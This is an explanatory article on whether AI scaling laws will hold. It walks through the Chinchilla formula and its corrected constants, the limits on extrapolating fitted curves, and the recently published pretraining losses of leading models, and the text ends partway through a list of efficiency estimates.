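# Whether AI scaling laws will hold, and how real-world complexity limits forecasts of AI progress

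## From computing power to economic value: the argument in five steps

Scaling laws in artificial intelligence (AI) are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it learned from and the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit them to the results of many training runs. Because the error has fallen so regularly, many forecasters extrapolate the trend. In November 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that the pretraining loss of its models, which is their average error in predicting the next piece of text or code, had fallen steeply that year. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, reported that the company's AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

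Both findings can be true at once, because they lie at different points on the way from computing power to economic value. Anyone who reasons from one end of that path to the other relies on five claims:

1. More computing power and data lower a model's prediction error in a regular way.
2. Computing power and data will keep growing.
3. Lower error, together with further training, brings greater ability.
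4. Ability shown on tests carries over to real work.
5. Ability at real work soon becomes economic value.

Steps 1 to 3 form the scaling argument. The evidence for them, such as data on training runs, chip purchases and test scores, comes largely from AI companies and the people who track them. Steps 4 and 5 concern everyone else, and the difficulty there is that real work is messy. Goals are unclear, other people are involved, context is missing, mistakes can do serious harm, and usually no program can grade the result. For example, a model can pass a law exam by answering questions written to have answers, but a lawyer's client may not know what to ask.

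One step can fail while the others hold. The error could keep falling with computing power exactly as the formulas predict, but step 2 would fail if electricity ran short. Models could also become very able while firms take twenty years to reorganise around them. Steps 1 to 4 would then hold, but step 5 would fail because it depends almost entirely on the economic value arriving soon. Much of the disagreement over AI forecasts is between people defending one step and people attacking a different one.

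### The vocabulary

A scaling law connects four quantities: the loss, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the total compute (*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, 2024). Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In a neural network, the kind of program behind all the leading systems, most parameters are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one.

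Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. (Some writers also use "compute" for the chips or their speed.) *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual approximation for training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because compute depends on both numbers, a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between a bigger model and more data.

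Pretraining is the first and broadest phase of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model a broad store of facts, styles and patterns of reasoning, even though the procedure doesn't target any of them specifically.

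The loss measures how well the model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average it over text they kept out of training. If that probability is one half, the loss is 0.69 (in natural logarithms); at one quarter it is 1.39, and at one it is zero. Many researchers call this average the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The average loss cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict another person's next word every time. OpenAI concedes that the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

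After pretraining, developers train the model further, and the most important method is now reinforcement learning. They set the model tasks and reward the outputs they want. They can base the reward on human preferences or, for mathematics and programming, on a check that the answer is correct. The second approach requires tasks with checkable answers, and messy work includes few of those.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after it has been trained. Until about 2024, it mainly affected how much a model cost to run. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so more inference compute can improve the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from inference compute and from further training after pretraining, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining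 runs.

These gains complicate step 3. OpenAI notes that reasoning at length greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce the pretraining loss at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's loss figures as a sign that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A scaling law can predict the loss, but the loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. OpenAI treats new skills in mathematics and cybersecurity as consequences of lower loss, but it acknowledges that nobody could have said beforehand at what level they would arrive.

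Researchers measure ability itself with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Those that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 were of little use by the time of GPT-4, because the newer models answered nearly everything correctly. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which allows comparisons between models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024; OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A point on the index has no fixed equivalent in hours of work or in money, so any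 such equivalent has to come from steps 4 and 5.

A single score also hides how uneven the models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because the models can answer graduate-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture, or fail to recover from a small error halfway through a long job. It also describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Some of that gap comes from problems such as test questions leaking into the training data, and the rest comes from how narrow the tests are.

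### A law, a trend and a forecast

The word "scaling" covers three different claims, and a good deal of confusion follows from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A scaling law relates the inputs used to train a model to its loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and compute, and some of these trends spanned a factor of more than ten million. Such a formula predicts about what loss a developer should get by training a model of a given size on a given amount of data, but not when anyone will do so. A scaling law is not a physical law like the laws of motion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes it as a "local empirical model" because the slope can differ from one range of experiments to another.

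A scaling trend is a record over calendar time of either inputs, such as the compute used for the largest models, or measured ability, such as the ECI. A trend in inputs results from people raising money, buying chips and finding buildings with enough power. They did so partly because a scaling law gave them reason to expect a return, but they could have chosen not to.

GPT-5 shows that growth in pretraining compute can stop even if the relation between compute and loss holds. Pretraining compute had grown roughly a hundredfold with each earlier GPT generation, and by that pattern GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so the trend stopped for at least one generation. The article gives two reasons. A run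 of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up a large share of OpenAI's chips for months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Neither reason requires any change in the relation between compute and loss, although headlines at the time announced the death of scaling.

That episode does not prove that the law held, since OpenAI never made the larger run that would have tested it. The steep fall in loss during 2026 also calls for caution. OpenAI's series follows successive models over time, and the company credits the recent drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Better methods lower the loss at any given level of compute, so the fall may combine movement along an existing curve with a shift to a better one. On its own, it is evidence only of a trend.

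A forecast assumes that a trend will continue past the last observation, and no training run can test that assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three courses for AI progress as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy ran short. It could continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. All three are compatible with the scaling laws researchers have measured.

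Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) is a short and influential statement of the whole argument, and it moves from law to trend to forecast within a few lines. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, begins by claiming that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This is more than the scaling laws establish, since they concern loss, and "intelligence" belongs to step 3. If the claim is right, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. The same law then gives forecasts of yearly progress that differ by a factor of five, depending on whether a company takes one year or five to increase its resources tenfold. Altman addresses this difference by remarking that one can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains, but that describes the returns on spending and leaves open who will pay.

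Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, whereas under Moore's Law, what a computer chip can do for its price doubles every 18 months. His third is that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. He gives price figures for the second observation but no data for the third, on which his forecast depends. The third also turns the five steps into a loop, because economic value at step 5 pays for the compute at step 2. If that value is slow to appear in ordinary offices, investors have to cover the cost for longer, which could eventually slow the growth of the largest models. Altman expects daily life to go on much as before in the short run, and the software agent he imagines needs a lot of human supervision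 and is surprisingly bad at some things.

Other forecasts of AI's effects are lab-centred, meaning that they rest mainly on inputs, test scores and research speed inside AI companies. A prominent example is the AI 2027 scenario by the AI Futures Project. The technology writer Ramez Naam, one of its critics, objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that tests a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks, so forecasts that extend the scores have the same bias. His counter-evidence also comes from inside OpenAI and Google, but it describes work their staff actually wanted done.

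Lab-centred forecasters focus on AI companies because a company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals, banks or ministries to change how they work, and can put a useful result into its next model without first finding a customer. On this view, steps 4 and 5 need to hold early only for one kind of work, in a handful of firms whose employees know the tools best. OpenAI considers it conceivable that AI will produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Its agents' record on two-to-four-hour tasks also comes from OpenAI and from AI research.

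## What a scaling law states

The claim that more computing power and data lower a model's prediction error in a regular way is the only one of the five steps with an equation. Hestness and colleagues reported an early version of this claim in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They found that the error of neural networks falls as a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the error by the same fraction, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues established the pattern for language models three years later. In their fits, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by 5%, whether the model was small or large.

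The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which is why the parameter count alone can represent a whole design. But the researchers acknowledged a defect in their formulas. A pure power law keeps falling towards zero, whereas the loss on real text has to level off above zero. Later work therefore builds on a formula with a minimum loss above zero.

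### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the final losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test its conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

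- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of data, with B and β playing the same roles.

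Chinchilla's published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They hold for one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so a loss of 1.9 here is not comparable with 1.9 from another laboratory. The exponents α and β are much larger than the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size, but they are not directly comparable because they apply only to the loss above the floor E, while Kaplan's applies to the whole loss.

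Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the model-size penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data penalty is 0.163. Adding both to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

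Multiplying both numbers by ten, to 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, raises the compute a hundredfold. The model-size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the data penalty by 10^0.28, or 1.9. Their sum falls from 0.25 to 0.12, so the loss above the floor halves, but the total loss falls only about 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1, compared with 5.4 for a perfect predictor.

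### The corrected constants

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the data, so they recovered each run's model size, compute and loss from the position and colour of its dot in a chart from the original paper. Fitting the same formula to 240 of these points gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

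Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The more serious fault was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it had found the best constants. The original team confirmed this. The same fault explains why the original margins of error were implausibly small. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

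The worked example comes out as follows with each set of constants (small differences in the sums come from rounding).

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size penalty, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss of the smaller model | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with both numbers ten times larger | 1.81 | 1.89 |
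| Share of the above-floor loss that remains | 50% | 44% |

The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for the smaller model, because both describe models not far from the ones that supplied the data. The corrected formula attributes more of that loss to the floor and less to a shortage of data, so it leaves less room for improvement. Under the corrected formula, a hundredfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the loss above the floor (56% instead of 50%) but a smaller amount of loss (0.09 instead of 0.12). The published formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, which is about where the corrected formula puts the floor, and therefore at or beyond the limit of any model.

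The corrected constants are also uncertain. The standard error is 0.03 for the floor and 1,293 for B, which is more than half of B's estimated value. Reading the losses from a colour scale limited their precision to about 0.01.

### How to divide compute between size and data

Developers use the formula to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. The split is best when making the model 1% larger would lower the loss as much as using 1% more data.

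The two founding papers disagree on how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following them would make the model about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents close to 0.5, so the model and the data should each grow about tenfold.

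The industry had been following something close to Kaplan's advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each used about 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher, the published Chinchilla formula gives a model-size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher but was a quarter of the size and had more than four times the training data. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

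That comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. In a smaller experiment that controlled for this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with the same settings and 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, roughly the size that Kaplan's law recommends, and the other had 2.8 billion, roughly the size that Hoffmann's recommends. The smaller model reached the lower loss.

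Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' different answer mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of training. Kaplan's team used a schedule of the same length for all their models and treated losses measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. But a model halfway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, and it does worse than a model whose schedule ends at that point. Training on little data therefore looked less effective than it was, which biased the fit towards larger models.

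How Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters probably mattered too. They left out the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, because the curves were cleaner without it. One of their smallest networks, with two layers, has 6.4 million parameters in the table and only about 0.4 million elsewhere. In a network of 1.5 billion parameters, the table adds only about 5%. Between those two networks, size grows 3,750-fold by Kaplan's count but only about 230-fold with the table included, so a law fitted to the partial count makes model size appear to grow faster with compute.

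In 2024, Porian and colleagues investigated the disagreement experimentally, as did Pearce and Song in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. According to Zhao and Ren's *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), these studies showed that most of the gap is explained by the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens processed per training step and how compute was counted. So the dispute was largely about experimental method, and Chinchilla's answer has held up better. Hoffmann and colleagues also got nearly equal exponents on two other collections of text, one of them computer code.

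The refit also removed an inconsistency. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways. Two gave about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the published formula implied about 70. With the corrected constants, the formula also implies about 20, as the near-equal penalties in the table suggest.

Twenty tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on far more than twenty tokens per parameter. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which the best ratio was lower for better data.

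### A straight line and diminishing returns

If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the formula reduces to one variable, compute. The loss above the floor is then proportional to compute raised to a negative power, about −0.15 with the published exponents and −0.18 with the corrected ones. On a chart with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by ten, this relation is a straight line. Optimists about scaling point out that the line has no bend where returns suddenly collapse.

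On ordinary axes, the same curve flattens quickly. If a developer starts from Chinchilla and multiplies the compute by a hundred three times over, then under the published constants the first increase lowers the loss by 0.12, the second by 0.06 and the third by 0.03. Each increase uses a hundred times as much compute as the previous one and achieves half as much, so the improvement per FLOP falls about 200-fold at each step. The final model uses a million times Chinchilla's compute to lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.72. With the corrected exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of about 90, but the curve has the same shape.

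Both readings are consistent with the formula, but they rest on different assumptions about compute and the value of a lower loss. As long as compute grows by a constant factor each year, the excess loss also shrinks by a constant factor each year, and progress looks steady from year to year.

The value of a lower loss is harder to settle, because the formula contains no term for what a model can do and so gives no basis for choosing between two measures of progress. If progress is counted in halvings of the excess loss, it advances by an equal step each time resources are multiplied by the same factor. Sam Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources amounts to counting this way. The same steps shrink towards zero if progress is measured by the fall in the loss itself.

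### Why the loss might follow a power law

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the three-part structure of their formula from learning theory but fitted the exponents to data. For simple two-layer networks, theory suggests that the model-size penalty should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, an exponent of 0.5. The measured exponents are all lower, so real models improve more slowly with scale than this theory suggests.

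One family of explanations for scaling laws is based on the distribution of patterns in the data. In natural language, a few patterns are very common and many are rare. Almost every page of English contains a plural verb after a plural noun, but the melting point of a particular alloy may appear in only a handful of documents. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because the rare items together make up a substantial share of the total.

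*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a derivation. It treats learning as the acquisition of separate patterns, ranked from most to least frequent, and assumes that the frequency of the pattern at rank k is proportional to 1/k^s, with s greater than 1. (The paper uses a different letter for s.) The loss above the floor is the sum, over all patterns, of each pattern's frequency times the model's remaining error on it. Models learn frequent patterns first, so at any moment a model has learned roughly everything up to some rank K and almost nothing beyond it. Its excess loss is then the combined frequency of the patterns beyond K, which shrinks as K^−(s−1), a power law in K.

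K depends on the amount of data, because a model cannot learn a pattern that is absent from its training examples. A set of D examples will probably contain only the patterns with a frequency above about 1/D. K therefore grows as D^(1/s), and the excess loss falls as D^(−(s−1)/s). If s is 1.5, ten times as much data lets the model learn 4.6 times as many patterns and reduces the excess loss to 46% of its earlier value. If the model needs five or fifty examples of each pattern, the constants change but the exponents do not. A similar argument applies to model size, since a network with more parameters can store more patterns.

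On this account, returns diminish because the model has already learned the common patterns in the data, so each further improvement has to come from rarer ones. For s = 1.5, the theory gives an exponent of one third, which also lies between the published and corrected values of β. That agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has made an independent list of the "patterns" in English from which to measure s. Zou and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, choosing s themselves. Their experiments confirm that the mathematics works under its assumptions, but don't establish whether language satisfies them.

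They also offer another explanation for why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagree about how to divide compute. In their view, Kaplan's law is correct when data are abundant and the number of training steps is the constraint, and Chinchilla's is correct when data are the constraint. But learning-rate schedules and accounting already explain most of the gap in real experiments, which leaves little for this theory to explain.

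If the exponents come from the data, they should change when the data change. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), describes the structure of the data as a leading hypothesis for where the exponents come from, and notes that the exponent can depend on how researchers prepare the data and how the network learns. It also says that the form of the law may be an artefact of fitting curves that are too inflexible.

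A model's architecture may also affect how steep the line is. The usual view, which goes back to Hestness and colleagues, is that a better architecture lowers the whole line without making it steeper, so it saves the same percentage of compute at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. They added layers to a model partway through training and found that a standard model needed 1.55 times as much compute to match it at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. They project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is about 8,000 times the compute of their largest test. If the steeper line holds that far, forecasts based on today's exponents will be too pessimistic about later architectures.

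### How far a fitted curve can be extended

The best evidence for extrapolation is that it has worked. Hoffmann and colleagues ran experiments at fixed compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They used the results to choose the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute, and it beat its rivals. Chen and colleagues trained a model with eight times the compute of any in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and the hypothetical 700-billion-parameter model in the worked example would need about 20,000 times the compute of the largest of their fixed-budget experiments.

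Small errors in a fit grow as it is extrapolated further beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues used each of their methods separately to estimate how much data a compute-optimal model of a given size would need. For a model of 1 billion parameters, reading the best runs off the training curves gave 20 billion tokens and the formula gave 27 billion. For 10 trillion parameters, they gave 216 trillion and 1,425 trillion. Much of that gap came from the faulty fitting program, which had little visible effect within the range of the experiments.

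Even with a correct program, researchers would still have to choose a formula. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of their curves levelling off at the upper end, so a law without a floor fitted their data well. If extrapolated far enough, such a law predicts losses below any floor. Data from a limited range can fit both kinds of law, because a slightly lower floor combined with a slightly flatter slope gives almost the same curve over that range. The floor is the constant that matters most for long-range forecasts, but no experiment gets close enough to measure it directly. The published and corrected floors differ by 0.12, which is as large as the entire reduction in loss that the published formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

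The line may not be straight either. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their results, as lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest third of the points gave different predictions. They left the curvature out of their formula and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Zhao and Ren cite several studies, including one by Caballero and colleagues from 2023, in which learning curves systematically bend away from a single power law. From the smaller runs in the Chinchilla data, Zhao and Ren first estimated that the best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.67. Correcting for the bend and other distortions lowered the exponent to between 0.53 and 0.56, close to the value Hoffmann and colleagues had found with the full range of runs.

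Zhao and Ren explain why an obvious remedy, a more flexible formula, often makes forecasts worse. Such a formula adds several power laws together or includes breaks where the slope changes. Over a narrow range, two power laws with similar exponents are almost indistinguishable, so random variation between runs determines how the fit divides the loss between them. The resulting error becomes severe when the curve is extended beyond the data.

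A break is even harder to foresee, because runs on one side of it give little information about the slope on the other. Kaplan and colleagues' curve has a lump near 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the best network changes from one layer to two. They had data from both sides of the lump, so they could leave the one-layer networks out of the fit, but a forecaster working at the largest scale has no data from beyond the next break.

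## Whether the laws hold in the largest models

Late in 2024, several news reports suggested that the largest models had already fallen short of the scaling curve. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected these reports that December. The Information reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was disappointing the company and that Anthropic had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Also in December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a large academic conference that the era of pretraining was ending because developers had run out of internet text, as the hosts recount in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*.

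OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to an unenthusiastic reception. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Together, the two releases could easily be taken as a sign that the returns to scale had run out.

The rival explanation, already given for GPT-5, is that chips were scarce and other improvements were cheaper. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and continuing the GPT series' growth would have occupied around half of them for three months. Training models to reason brought comparable gains, for a time, at a small fraction of the cost. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis also disputed the story about Claude 3.5 Opus. It said that Anthropic finished the model, that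 the model was as good as its size would predict, and that Anthropic then used it internally to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is plausible given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Anthropic had little reason to sell a large model once a smaller one could do most of the same work.

None of these reports gave a model's loss, so none could show that a model had a higher loss than the scaling law predicted. A disappointing improvement is also weak evidence that the law has failed. Under the Chinchilla formula, each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss about half as much as the one before, so a smaller improvement after GPT-4 than before it is roughly what the law predicts.

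Comparisons between companies are no better as a test. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suspects that xAI was making up for weaker methods with money. If he is right, Grok 4 performed worse than a model of the same scale built with better methods would have, so its results don't show whether the scaling laws still hold at that scale.

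### The published losses

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has been through pretraining only. He wants developers to compare models by loss and to agree on limits to development that refer to it. Microsoft then published the loss of its model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test data.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What the developer reports |
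|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | Close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| An OpenAI model Pachocki doesn't name | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Models OpenAI expects next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The third column converts the loss back into a probability (strictly, a geometric mean). This probability rises only from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and a system that settles open mathematical questions.

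The decline was not steady. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but Mowshowitz notes that their losses differ little. The steep fall began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2 to a model that OpenAI has so far kept internal. He reads the graph as showing that GPT-4.5 was an exception to the flat stretch because of its size, and that it scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So the extra compute in GPT-4.5 apparently did lower its loss. People were disappointed by how little ability came with the lower loss, which is a problem for step 3 and not for the scaling law.

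Microsoft's figure is a useful check because a different company trained the model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the number is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and had permission to use the same test set. But his claims have varied. In October he told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. By November he said the two were "in the same ballpark."

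The series warrants caution because its test data are a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes. Adding more code to the training data will lower this loss even if the model gets no better at chemistry or law. Pachocki himself warns that code would be a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

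OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. A larger vocabulary splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the file as well as GPT-4 did would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch may therefore hide some real progress, but the switch came too early to explain the fall in 2026.

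The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Microsoft's result can't resolve the question, because a fault in the files or the tokenizer would affect the score of any model tested with them.

### Losses without compute

Even if every figure is accurate, the series cannot be used to test a scaling law, because OpenAI published neither the compute nor the training method for the points. In the law's one-variable form, L = E + A/C^α, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could come from more compute (C), a better method that lowers A, or both.

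Outsiders cannot even work out how much compute the fall would have taken with GPT-4's methods, because they don't know the floor for OpenAI's code. If α is 0.15, as Chinchilla's published constants imply, a floor of 0.5 gives about 20 times GPT-4's compute, and a floor of 0.65 gives about 310 times.

Pachocki doesn't know where the floor is either. He expects progress on the loss to appear to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but this expectation makes his view of the loss as a measure of intelligence hard to refute, because he could explain a stalled loss by saying the floor is near.

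A proper test requires several models trained by one method at different levels of compute, the same held-out text for all of them, and a prediction for the largest model made before its training ends. OpenAI published one such test in its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The company fitted a scaling law with a minimum achievable loss to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code. No developer of the leading models has published a comparable test for a larger model.

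The nearest recent equivalent comes from Magic, a small company that builds coding models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the losses of four models trained with one recipe, on anything from about 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic measures loss in bits per byte, meaning the model's total error on a text divided by the length of the text in bytes. Because bytes are the same for everyone, the choice of tokenizer no longer matters. (Suleyman suggests the same unit for future comparisons between companies.)

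| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on recent research papers | Loss on private code |
|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 0.527 | 0.246 |
| 1.1 × 10²² | 0.463 | 0.222 |
| 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.407 | 0.202 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.383 | 0.194 |

More compute lowered the loss every time, but the last improvement was surprisingly small. On research papers, the loss fell by 0.064, then 0.056, then 0.024. Under a power law with a floor, these falls should shrink by a roughly constant factor, but they shrank by an eighth and then by more than half. Compute grew fourteenfold in the middle step and tenfold in the last, which explains only part of the difference. Returns to compute may be falling faster than a power law predicts, or Magic may have split the compute of its largest run badly between model size and data. Magic doesn't publish parameter or token counts, and four points are too few to decide. The largest run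 also used only about 1/600 of the 10²⁷ FLOP needed to continue the old GPT trend.

### Gains from compute and gains from better methods

In a set of runs like Magic's, a gain from compute is a move along one recipe's curve, and a gain in algorithmic efficiency is a switch to a recipe with a lower curve. Developers usually express the efficiency gain as the factor of compute saved.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on an earlier Microsoft model, describes a development process organised around such gains. In reading notes on the report, jianyuh (2026) explains that the team trains a "ladder" of increasingly large models with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and fits the formula above to their losses. It then trains a second ladder with the proposed change. Solving the first ladder's formula for C gives the compute that the old method would need to reach the new method's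 loss. If the old method would need 3 × 10²² FLOP and the new one needed 10²², the gain is threefold. The team uses ladders to see whether the gain persists as models grow. Magic tries each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, because it found that many tricks that help tiny models don't help big ones.

Current estimates of these gains differ widely:

- Magic claims that its recipe matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public parameters, on about a fiftieth of the compute.
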